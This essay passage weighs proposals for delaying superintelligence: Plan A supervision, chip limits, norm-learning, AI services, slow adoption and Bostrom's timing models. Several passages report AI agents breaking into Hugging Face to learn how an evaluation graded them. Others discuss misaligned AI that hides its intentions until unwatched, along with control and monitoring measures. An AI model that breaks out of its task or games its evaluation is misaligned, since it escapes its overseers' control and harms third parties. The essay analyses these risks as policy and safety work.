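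The zones are also more intrusive than tracking chips. Some critics called even the tracking an "Orwellian dystopia", but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects that objection. Its case is reasonable, because few people own AI chips and governments already restrict who may buy them. But inspecting the fastest-growing part of every economy would reveal much more about companies and their customers.

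### Who decides when to go on

The American and Chinese governments would decide together when to raise the ceiling. Other countries would be what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but would have little power to stop the two leading countries from going too fast.

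In one scene, regulators discover a training method that looks unsafe, and the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until both agree to ban it. In general, a ban applies everywhere if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider a method unsafe. An essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that this amounts to the well-informed use of force. The criticism is fair because the scenario gives no procedure for settling a dispute between two powers that both refuse to yield, though open research would at least give both sides the same facts.

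A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined how joint supervision might fail. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use, and some academics suspect the AI has also become more intelligent. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are busy with complaints about biased models and harm to fish. By the time they contact their Indian counterparts, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. No single step seems worth a diplomatic crisis, so nobody intervenes. The commenter doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two this way.

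Governments face a harder decision at the end of the halt. They are supposed to continue only once they are very certain that the AIs are aligned, but the AIs will have done most of the research behind that judgement. Ngo wanted a slower handover than the scenario describes, and according to Mowshowitz its authors would prefer one too. The plan allows for this but doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough.

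### Stopping, or building fewer chips

The scenario also outlines an alternative, "Plan S", in which governments shut down the development of more capable AI altogether. It resembles the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. In discussing the scenario, one of its authors called Plan S "a serious proposal" that "might even be better than Plan A". The team chose Plan A mainly because they expect any deal to break down eventually, and they want the world to do as much safety research as possible in the time it has.

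Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefers a shutdown. In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted, he predicted that people working with AI on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He thought people were unlikely to listen if the true answer was that modern methods could never produce a safe superintelligence. He still saw some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that convinced world leaders to switch to Plan S.

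One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement favoured a version close to Wei Dai's original story. Governments would stop general capability work as soon as possible but allow a few narrow uses, such as drug development. People would then spend 50 to 100 years learning to use the AI of 2026. He expected this to bring a computer revolution bigger than the first. He doubted that most people wanted to live in the society Plan A describes, even with $1 million a year each. A larger dividend doesn't settle that objection, which is as much about taste as about safety.

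Another commenter, who had worked on the scenario's website, proposed "Plan A*", which would restrict the supply of chips. Governments would rely on the shortage of compute to slow everything down, without building large numbers of data centres or trying to stop progress in algorithms. He thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Someone replied that it was one of about five plans that could compete with Plan A.

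A third commenter wanted to go further and destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories depend on. He estimated that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give the world time to negotiate a new agreement if the first one collapsed. He argued that governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas. An author replied that this was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but worried that a covert project would gain a greater advantage in a world with so few chips.

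Davidson also leaned towards restricting hardware. In Forethought's essay, he proposed banning new chip factories and new compute at first, and letting capability rise slowly through better software. His main reason was that a huge stock of chips would make any race after a breakdown faster and more dangerous. He also noted that governments could easily allow more chips later, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres once people depended on them.

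He acknowledged a serious cost, since developers with less compute might have to rely on smaller models whose reasoning nobody can follow instead of large models that reason in words people can read. A reader of Forethought's essay added that governments can control compute fairly easily but would struggle to agree on which software research to allow.

Davidson's argument about keeping options open seems persuasive, but a shortage of chips would also reduce the benefits. With fewer chips, there would be fewer AI scientists and engineers, and less permit revenue to fund the dividend. Plan A offers people far more in the interim than the chip-supply plans do, but they would have to live alongside much more capable AI.

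### Whether top experts in the millions count as limited AI

AI as capable as the best human experts is very different from the modest, closely held tools in Dai's version of the interim story. In Plan A, AI runs most of the economy and people everywhere have access to it. Plan A does keep AI below a level it presents as safe, but that level is very high.

The main objection is that superintelligence would arrive well before 2040. A reader responding to Mowshowitz argued that millions of AIs could not work at the level of top experts for years without producing it, and he expected it within a few years of such a plan starting. The AIs would be skilled at AI research, which is the main thing the plan tries to limit, and they would work alongside people who could profit from a breakthrough.

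People might also lose control without any AI breaking a rule. Another commenter wondered whether humanity had already given up its power by 2031 in the scenario, having handed so many decisions to AI. If AI advises the voters, staffs the ministries and earns nearly all the income, people could keep the legal right to overrule it but have little practical ability to do so.

The authors replied to the first objection in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. Their case for safety at this level rests mainly on containing AI that may not be aligned. They said that if containment would fail at the level of top experts, governments should halt at whatever lower level it still works. They added that if alignment took longer than a couple of years, the story would be similar but spread over more years. The commenter who had raised the objection was not reassured and suggested that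 the safe level might be below that of the reasoning models that already existed.

The reply makes the plan more flexible, but it doesn't explain how anyone would recognise the safe level before passing it. Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why developers couldn't just correct faults as they appeared, as she expected OpenAI to do after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Kokotajlo stressed that the worst failures may stay hidden, because a misaligned AI that understood its situation could behave well until it no longer needed to. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far less capable than the ones in the scenario. Developers noticed what those agents had done and could respond, but they might not be able to do so with a system that was better at hiding its intentions.

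Halting at a lower level of capability would also become harder with time. Early in the 2030s, it would mean giving up benefits that people had only heard about. By 2035, most Americans would depend on a dividend from AI, and a government would have to cut their income to return to a weaker generation of systems. For the proposed lower halt to be a real option, governments probably need to choose it before the first large payments arrive.

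## Useful AI without a worldwide agreement

The draft treaty and Plan A both require the United States and China to agree on a limit and enforce it. Rohin Shah's version of the interim story might work without such an agreement, as long as safe, useful AI could compete in the market. Companies would then build safe AI because it sold well, and each government would regulate AI at home, without anyone having to stop a rival from building more powerful AI.

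### Teaching AI what not to do

Shah set out part of the reasoning in 2019. He thought that if people can keep studying AI and building better versions, they will eventually get AI that does what they want, and that until then AI only has to avoid mistakes bad enough to end that process. He expected ordinary research to keep improving AI's grasp of what to do. But he thought catastrophe happens when an AI doesn't know what *not* to do, and he had found little work on teaching AI this.

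People teach each other what not to do through norms. A contract with a cleaner doesn't mention vases, but both sides assume the cleaner won't break them on purpose. Children learn not to litter or take other people's things. Shah thought AI could learn norms too, and more easily than human values, because people pick up their society's norms fairly well but don't know exactly what they value. Researchers could also start at once, since they already know many norms to test an AI against.

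An AI might infer norms from what it sees. A clean carpet, for instance, suggests that people don't walk on it in muddy shoes. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) formalizes this idea with artificial agents that assume most members of a group follow the same rules while pursuing their own desires. This assumption lets a newcomer work out the rules.

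Norms might be enough to prevent catastrophe because so many of them are prohibitions. An AI trying to seize power would probably have to steal, deceive people or use force, and nearly every society forbids these things. An AI that respected these prohibitions might do only limited damage even if it had the wrong goals.

People would stay in charge. If they later wanted an AI to settle space without supervision, they could first work out what they valued and how to align such a system. Shah still favoured this division of labour in 2023, when he worked at Google DeepMind. In the interview *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said people could ask AI to invent technology or acquire resources without letting it decide what the future should look like. Where people were unsure what they wanted, the AI would do nothing or take a cautious default action.

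Shah conceded that powerful AI would probably change technology quickly, and that norms might have to change just as fast. He thought an AI given a fixed set of norms would very likely find the permitted plan closest to a forbidden one. One reader pointed out that even a good norm could fail if an AI followed it with superhuman skill. People encourage each other to say interesting things, which is harmless because nobody is extremely good at it, but such an AI might produce something people could not stop reading.

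Updating norms as the world changes might avoid this. Hadfield (2025) also argues in *Alignment is social* that AI should adapt to a society's norms as they change, and that static documents such as constitutions are insufficient. But an AI can only learn a norm that people have already formed. Societies may need years to decide what they think of a new technology, so even a perfectly obedient AI would have little guidance on things it had just made possible. Shah's approach therefore works best if change is slow, but it provides no way to slow change down.

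Rohin Shah was confident that the world could do without an agreement, mainly because he expected developers to correct problems while they were still minor. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019, he said that developers were likely to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He also thought that if AI did cause extinction, it would almost certainly have deceived people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an AI deceiving them before then.

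By 2023 he told Wiblin that he would generally favour a worldwide AI slowdown if somebody could enforce it, though he was less sure whether any single developer should slow down. So he never offered norm-following AI as a reason to reject an agreement.

### Many services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed another way to limit AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He looked at how people produce AI systems and what those systems do, which is mostly to provide services by performing tasks. Earlier researchers had usually pictured superintelligence as a single mind pursuing goals. Drexler called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

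A company looking for a drug might use one service to search the literature, another to propose molecules and a third to predict which are toxic. Each would stop once it had returned its result, and none would need a goal that outlasted the job. A full range of such services could together be as capable as an AGI. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". Agents would exist too, but as products for particular jobs.

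This approach limits how AI is organised but not how capable it becomes. Developers could use the services to automate AI research. Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, noted that this could lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability as AI improves AI, even before anyone built a general agent. Drexler's services might be safer than an agent with open-ended goals, but they would not give humanity a long interim period. Somebody could also use the services to design such an agent.

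### Slow adoption as a source of time

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor expect delay even without an agreement. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argued that AI will take decades to transform the economy because people and organisations take that long to change. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they stressed that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

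"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes the invention of AI methods from the development of products and the spread of those products through society. Invention can be very fast without the later stages speeding up to match. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

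Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes could cause serious harm. Epic, a medical-records company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which came too late to help give an early warning. Developers also can't let AI learn by trial and error on real patients or busy roads. AlphaZero learned board games in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop.

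Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can make companies careless, but they think governments know how to deal with that. Steamboat operators and meatpackers neglected safety because other people suffered the harm, until regulation made the companies bear the consequences. Among makers of self-driving cars, Cruise took more risks than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Countries have less reason to compete by lowering safety standards, because most of the accidents from unsafe AI happen in the country that adopts it.

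The Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges two large gaps in the argument. Social media companies did compete at the expense of safety, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. The essay also leaves out military AI, although fear of a rival's weapons is one of the main reasons governments might want an agreement.

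Its account of human control differs from Wei Dai's, in which limited AI needs little autonomy. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people can approve every action an AI takes. In most settings, they write, either the person ends up approving actions without really checking them or the company loses to a less safe competitor. They prefer to audit systems before use, monitor them for unusual behaviour, give them only the access a task requires and install circuit breakers that stop them automatically.

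They also don't ask anyone to delay superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as usually described. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk and oppose efforts to keep advanced AI in few hands, because that would concentrate power. In their version, the long wait is a forecast about how society will behave, with no limit in place if the forecast is wrong.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

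In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) later admitted, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, that their original essay had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test AI. They also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

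The first admission weakens the case for relying on slow adoption. Hospitals and banks can take decades to adopt a system, but that delay doesn't protect anyone from what the system does during testing.

Kapoor and Narayanan still think that problems will become visible before they become catastrophic. The agents' behaviour came to light while they were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, but that companies need to invest in better ones as agents improve. They want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with improving agents.

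Narayanan (2026) said in a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the whole framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example if AI begins to improve itself recursively. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The main objection to this version predates all of these works. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen considered a proposal to make AI safe by limiting it to giving advice, which people would then review and carry out. He argued that agents, meaning AIs that act on their own conclusions, would outcompete such tools.

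Part of his argument is about speed. By Amdahl's law, if human checking takes a fraction *h* of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. Suppose an AI drafts a contract in an hour and a lawyer takes another hour to check it. Dropping the check would double the output. If a better AI writes the draft in one minute, dropping the check would multiply the output by 61. The temptation to remove the lawyer therefore grows as AI improves, even if the lawyer is as useful as before.

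People may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players chose among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People's contribution shrank until it consisted mainly of preparing openings.

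Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because an AI that can act can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game had reached. An agent can behave like a tool when action doesn't help, so in principle it should never do worse than one.

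This second argument has a good reply. Developers of early chatbots spent nearly all their training compute on predicting a fixed collection of text, and little on making the result behave like an assistant, so prediction alone can produce a great deal of intelligence. But the reply doesn't help anyone who wants to keep AI as a tool, because a competitor may be able to turn a capable predictor into an agent with little extra work.

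Gwern acknowledged that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thought there would always be pressure to adopt them. He cited Drexler's report for the opposing view that narrow tools win commercially despite the advantages of agency.

### The evidence from 2026

Gwern was right about the direction of the market. The public can now buy AI agents that can do day-long software tasks. Companies build agents because users want them and it makes business sense, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. By February 2026, Clark was describing parts of the internet as full of AI agents talking to one another (*Into the mist*, 2026).

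Unger and Narayanan (2026) write in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that economic incentives and the culture of computer science both favour replacing workers over helping them. They believe developers could choose differently, but only with deliberate effort.

Agents have not succeeded everywhere. Software suits them unusually well because a programmer can often test the result and undo a bad change. Elsewhere, unreliability is a bigger obstacle. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. Some businesses also refuse to deal with agents. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports in *Engineering at Machine Speed* that United Airlines banned AI agents from booking tickets and that Amazon blocked other companies' shopping agents. This uneven pattern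 is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

The success of agents doesn't refute Drexler either. A coding agent with a defined task, a budget and a deadline acts on its own, so Gwern would call it an agent, but it also fits the definition of a bounded service. Its safety depends on whether it stays within its bounds. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were given an evaluation, which is a bounded task, and pursued it by breaking into another company's computers.

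That incident also raises a problem for Shah's approach. The norm against breaking into other people's property is old, and a model trained on human writing could almost certainly have stated it, so ignorance of the norm was probably not the agents' problem. Shah may be right that norms are easier to learn than values, but developers also need AI to obey norms when breaking them would help with the task.

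### What would have to be true

For this version to work, control must add so little expense and delay that careful companies can keep up with careless ones. Gwern's argument about speed is a strong objection to human approval of every step, but a weaker one to automatic monitoring, which may add little delay. One could compare how much time and money different companies spend on oversight, and whether those that spend more lose customers. If companies kept removing checks to match their rivals, market pressure would be reducing safety, and domestic regulation would have to counter that pressure.

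Developers also have to learn from small failures, as Shah expected. It would be encouraging if later incidents were less serious, or at least had different causes. If more capable agents kept breaking out of tests in similar ways, that would suggest companies were fixing individual failures without fixing the underlying causes. A year without reported incidents would be harder to interpret, because agents might have become either safer or better at hiding what they did.

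AI adoption in high-stakes work must stay slow enough for regulators and social norms to keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed watching the adoption rate, and their figures show why hours of use are more informative than the number of users. A hospital where doctors occasionally consult an AI is very different from one where AI agents prescribe drugs overnight.

The most demanding condition is that no company makes a sudden leap in capability, because neither slow adoption nor customers' preferences would prevent one. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, plan to test regularly whether agents can do open-ended AI research. In their first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that leading agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI has improved rapidly on tasks with easily checked answers, and expect its capabilities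 to keep improving quickly. If reviewers began to accept agents' papers, that would be a strong warning that the condition might soon fail.

Trying to manage without a worldwide agreement may well fail. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both figures are personal judgements, but even 20% is high for a plan with no other way to stop. Governments that hope to manage without an agreement therefore have good reason to prepare one anyway. Registering the world's AI chips could take more than a year, so governments that waited for a warning before starting might be too late.

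## The case for a short wait or none

The draft treaty and Plan A would both postpone superintelligence for years or decades, and superintelligence might have saved some of the people who die in the meantime. Aguirre replies that humanity can still build AGI later, but that would not help the people who had already died.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out this objection in the most detail. In 2003 he argued that even a very long delay in technology could be worthwhile if it made human extinction less likely, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people alive today count, and finds that the best wait is often a few years or less.

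### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a daily risk of death that slowly climbs. The operation may kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many healthy years. He might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, as humanity might wait for better safety research, though his heart could fail first. Bostrom thinks critics who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette are misleading, because someone who declines to play goes home safe.

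The comparison to a heart patient is accurate in that the alternative to superintelligence isn't safe, since about 170,000 people die every day. It is a weaker guide to who should decide, because whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's life, not just their own as the patient does.

Bostrom's simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the age of a typical person. If it goes well, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and people live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

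(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people could expect to live 60 more years after a successful launch, compared with 40 without one, the limit would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he had picked the 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. A reader pointed out that if only 3,000 billionaires got it, average life expectancy would barely change.

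### Choosing a date

Most advocates of restraint don't want to wait forever, so Bostrom's later models let people choose when to launch. In these models, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, which matches an average of 40 remaining years of life, and safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. The table gives the best wait if that proportion is 10%. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

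| What the model includes | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People value each future year 3% less than the year before | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
| Extra years matter less to people who already expect many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting future years lengthens the wait at first because most of the promised centuries of life are far off, while the risk of dying at launch is near. A better life afterwards shortens the wait, but only up to a point. Even if life became 10,000 times better, people would still want to be sure of reaching it, and waiting would still be worthwhile if safety was improving quickly enough. The last row accounts for caution about risk. Few people would flip a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying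 immediately, even though they would get the same number of years on average as if they didn't flip.

Both very fast and very slow safety research favour an early launch. In the simplest timing model, with an initial risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years if research cuts the risk by 10% a year and 1.7 years if it cuts the risk by 90% a year. If research cuts the risk by only 0.1% a year, there is no reason to wait, because people would die during the delay while safety barely improved. Long waits are best when the initial risk is very high and research is slow but still useful. One reader who rebuilt the model found that, for an initial risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 31 years, not the 14 Bostrom reported.

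After the best wait in these models, the launch can still be very dangerous. Under the assumptions in the last row of the table, people who start with a 20% risk launch when it is still 18%, and people who start with a 50% risk launch when it has fallen to 21%. If faster research halved the risk every year, both groups would launch at about 4%.

Averages also hide a conflict between groups. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a bad launch and more to gain from a good one, and many won't live long enough to see better odds. Bostrom argues that a society that gives priority to its worst-off members should therefore launch sooner than these models suggest. Someone who thinks that 70 years make a full life would favour waiting longer, to give the young a better chance of reaching that age. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that long lives seem less valuable today mainly because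 old age brings illness and loneliness.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In a more complex model, Bostrom separates the time before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can first study the real system and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, they reduce the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for the next year, and more slowly after that.

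Bostrom considers a case where AGI is five years away and safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. The best pause is about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. He then lets people speed up the work before AGI, and sums up the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At both risk levels, people would skip the five years entirely if they could, then pause for 1.3 years once they had the system.

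Developers should also respond to what they find during the pause. When Bostrom adds imperfect safety tests to the model, the average wait rises from 3.9 to 5.1 years in one scenario and falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another. Testing helps because developers can launch sooner when the results are good and later when they aren't.

This is nearly the opposite of the draft treaty, which would stop AI well below the danger point. Bostrom's order makes sense if developers can keep a powerful system contained while they study it. His model places all the danger from AI at launch, so it leaves out anything that could go wrong beforehand. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a much more capable system could do far more damage while being tested. If that danger is large, the case for rushing to AGI to study it is much weaker.

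Bostrom also has practical reasons for avoiding an early pause. If nothing bad happens, people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Development may move to secret or military projects. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance explosively once it ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent, especially under a worldwide ban that leaves nowhere for development to continue.

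He is more comfortable with a leading developer using up its lead on extra safety work, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months. He also sees some promise in the United States and China suspending large training runs for a fixed period if they are about equally advanced when dangerous systems are close. He stresses that none of his models, taken alone, supports a particular policy.

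One reader wondered whether people might repeat the calculation every year, find each time that they should wait three more years, and never launch. In the simplest timing model they do eventually launch, because the best moment to launch is when the risk falls to a certain level, and each year of safety research brings that closer. Political decisions could still postpone the launch indefinitely. Bostrom notes that the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, and that their successors may feel the same.

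### A simplified example

A much simpler calculation brings out what matters most. Let *h* be the share of people who die each year, and let *p*(*t*) be the risk that superintelligence built after *t* years kills everyone. Suppose the only aim is to give a person alive today the best chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. That chance is

e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

A person benefits only if they live through the wait and the launch then goes well. If *p* is the chance that the launch goes badly and *h* is the yearly chance of dying during the wait, waiting improves the person's chance of benefiting as long as *p* falls by more than *h*(1 − *p*) per year. The risk of death is multiplied by (1 − *p*) because someone who dies during the wait loses out only if the launch would have gone well.

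Carlsmith estimates *h*, the share of people who die each year, at 0.75%, based on 60 million deaths among 8 billion people. If the risk *p* is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if research could lower the risk by more than 0.75% × 0.8, or 0.6 percentage points. A drop from 20% to 19% would therefore justify the wait, but a drop to 19.5% would not.

Now suppose limited AI helps doctors prevent a third of deaths, so that *h* falls to 0.5%. The threshold drops to 0.4 points, so the same half-point of progress justifies the wait. The next table shows the best wait if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The figures illustrate the formula and are not forecasts.

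| Yearly death rate | Fall in risk needed at the start | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's figure) | 2 points a year | 5 months | 19% |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith's figure) | 0.6 points a year | 10 years | 7% |
| 0.5% (with help from limited AI) | 0.4 points a year | 14 years | 5% |

The result depends heavily on the choice of death rate. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's figure is too high, though he hasn't fully worked out why they disagree. The likely reason is that a constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average number of remaining years but puts too many deaths early. It implies 200 million deaths next year. The real number is less than a third of that, because much of the world is young and most people die late in life. For a short wait, the actual number of deaths is the better guide. Over several decades, the death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged,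 so the 10 and 14 years in the table are probably somewhat too long.

If limited AI saves lives, fewer people die during the wait, which weakens the main argument against a long delay. Bostrom accepts this. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI. The treatments wouldn't have to be ready yet, since a firm prospect of them would already raise people's life expectancy.

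Bostrom modelled a sharp fall in deaths, but he doubts that AI short of AGI would achieve it so quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. One reader complained that he hadn't estimated how likely such a fall was, although it could change his conclusion. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best wait and that AI might speed it up, but he gave no probability. He thought this possibility was another reason to pause late, when the available AI would be more capable. Plan A has that advantage over a treaty that freezes AI at an earlier level.

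The formula leaves out people who haven't been born yet. It also leaves out how good life is during the wait, so doubling everyone's income in that period would change the result only if it also saved lives. The formula assumes that research continues to reduce the risk, but the agreement might collapse and set off a race that raises it. It also assumes that superintelligence would end ordinary deaths as soon as it arrived. If the new treatments took another ten years to reach most people, launching sooner would save fewer lives than the formula implies.

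### Future generations and other dangers

Carlsmith calls ignoring future people in a decision about extinction "a morally glaring omission". If everyone dies, all later generations are lost too. A ten-year delay to the launch means many people alive today miss it, but humanity can still last as long as it otherwise would have.

Even a little concern for future people considerably lengthens the waits Bostrom calculated. One reader reran the simplest timing model, assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. People could still expect to live another 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 if they thought only of themselves. If they would give up half of their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case the reader tested.

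Waiting also endangers humanity as a whole, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might destroy it in the meantime. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year, or 10% over a century, rounding up an estimate by Toby Ord, one of the philosophers behind the Long Reflection. If *h* is this risk instead of the death rate in the simplified example, the threshold at *p* = 20% is only 0.08 points a year, and the best wait is 29 years.

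Carlsmith takes both kinds of background risk into account and concludes that a delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for several years, though maybe not for decades. His conclusion applies to an ideal world in which governments can start and stop a pause rationally and without side effects.

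The background risk could also rise during a delay. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI will make biological weapons available to more people faster than defences improve. If the yearly risk rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, the best wait in the example would fall from 29 years to 14. Limited AI could raise or lower this risk, so governments that want a long interim period have to prevent misuse of the AI they permit.

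Carlsmith also criticises advocates of restraint who would continue a pause even at a risk of 1% or less, or demand something close to proof before lifting it. Once research has removed most of the danger, another year of waiting may reduce the risk from AI by less than it adds in risk from other threats. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had already compared the two risks this way. Binder was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

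### Consent and the 97% figure

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his views of AI, was dismayed by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today and mostly measures how long and how well they live, not what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but the surgery comparison does assume a patient who badly wants the operation.

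Häggström also points out that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom says he is examining only one moral perspective, which Häggström calls a "deniability clause". Häggström fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's results literally.

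Bostrom answered similar complaints in the online discussion. He said he wouldn't endorse the paper's perspective as the whole truth about ethics, but that it might deserve some votes in a "moral parliament", where a person unsure which ethical theory is right gives each some influence. He also argued that a patient can decide for himself and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a company or government the right to act on the result without asking anyone.

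One reader objected to the 97% figure by imagining killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. In Bostrom's simplest model, this is exactly as good as a 97% chance of killing everyone. The reader thought the certain killing was better, since the survivors could have children, yet almost everyone would find it horrifying.

Bostrom replied that he meant the model to show only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk was acceptable. The model ignores fairness and people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. He is right about what the model shows, but the reader's example is a good reason not to decide the question by life expectancy alone.

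### When a pause is worth most

All these calculations depend on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what a government can promise without knowing that rate. He models a company whose AI, developed at full speed, would go from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months. The government wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1% a month and to delay no advance by more than a year, in case a rival overtakes the company.

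Without any safety work, the final model would be about 57 times more dangerous than the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times. Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months if the company devotes all its compute to safety. That makes about 17 months of safety work, and the company has at most 30 months for everything. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, the government can't keep both promises under any policy.

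Pausing late, as Bostrom recommends, has two advantages in Gan's model. Researchers may learn more from advanced systems, and their findings have less time to go out of date. But an early pause protects against more of the dangerous steps, and a late one can't undo a risk the company has already taken. So a late pause is better only if the company can stay below the ceiling until the pause begins.

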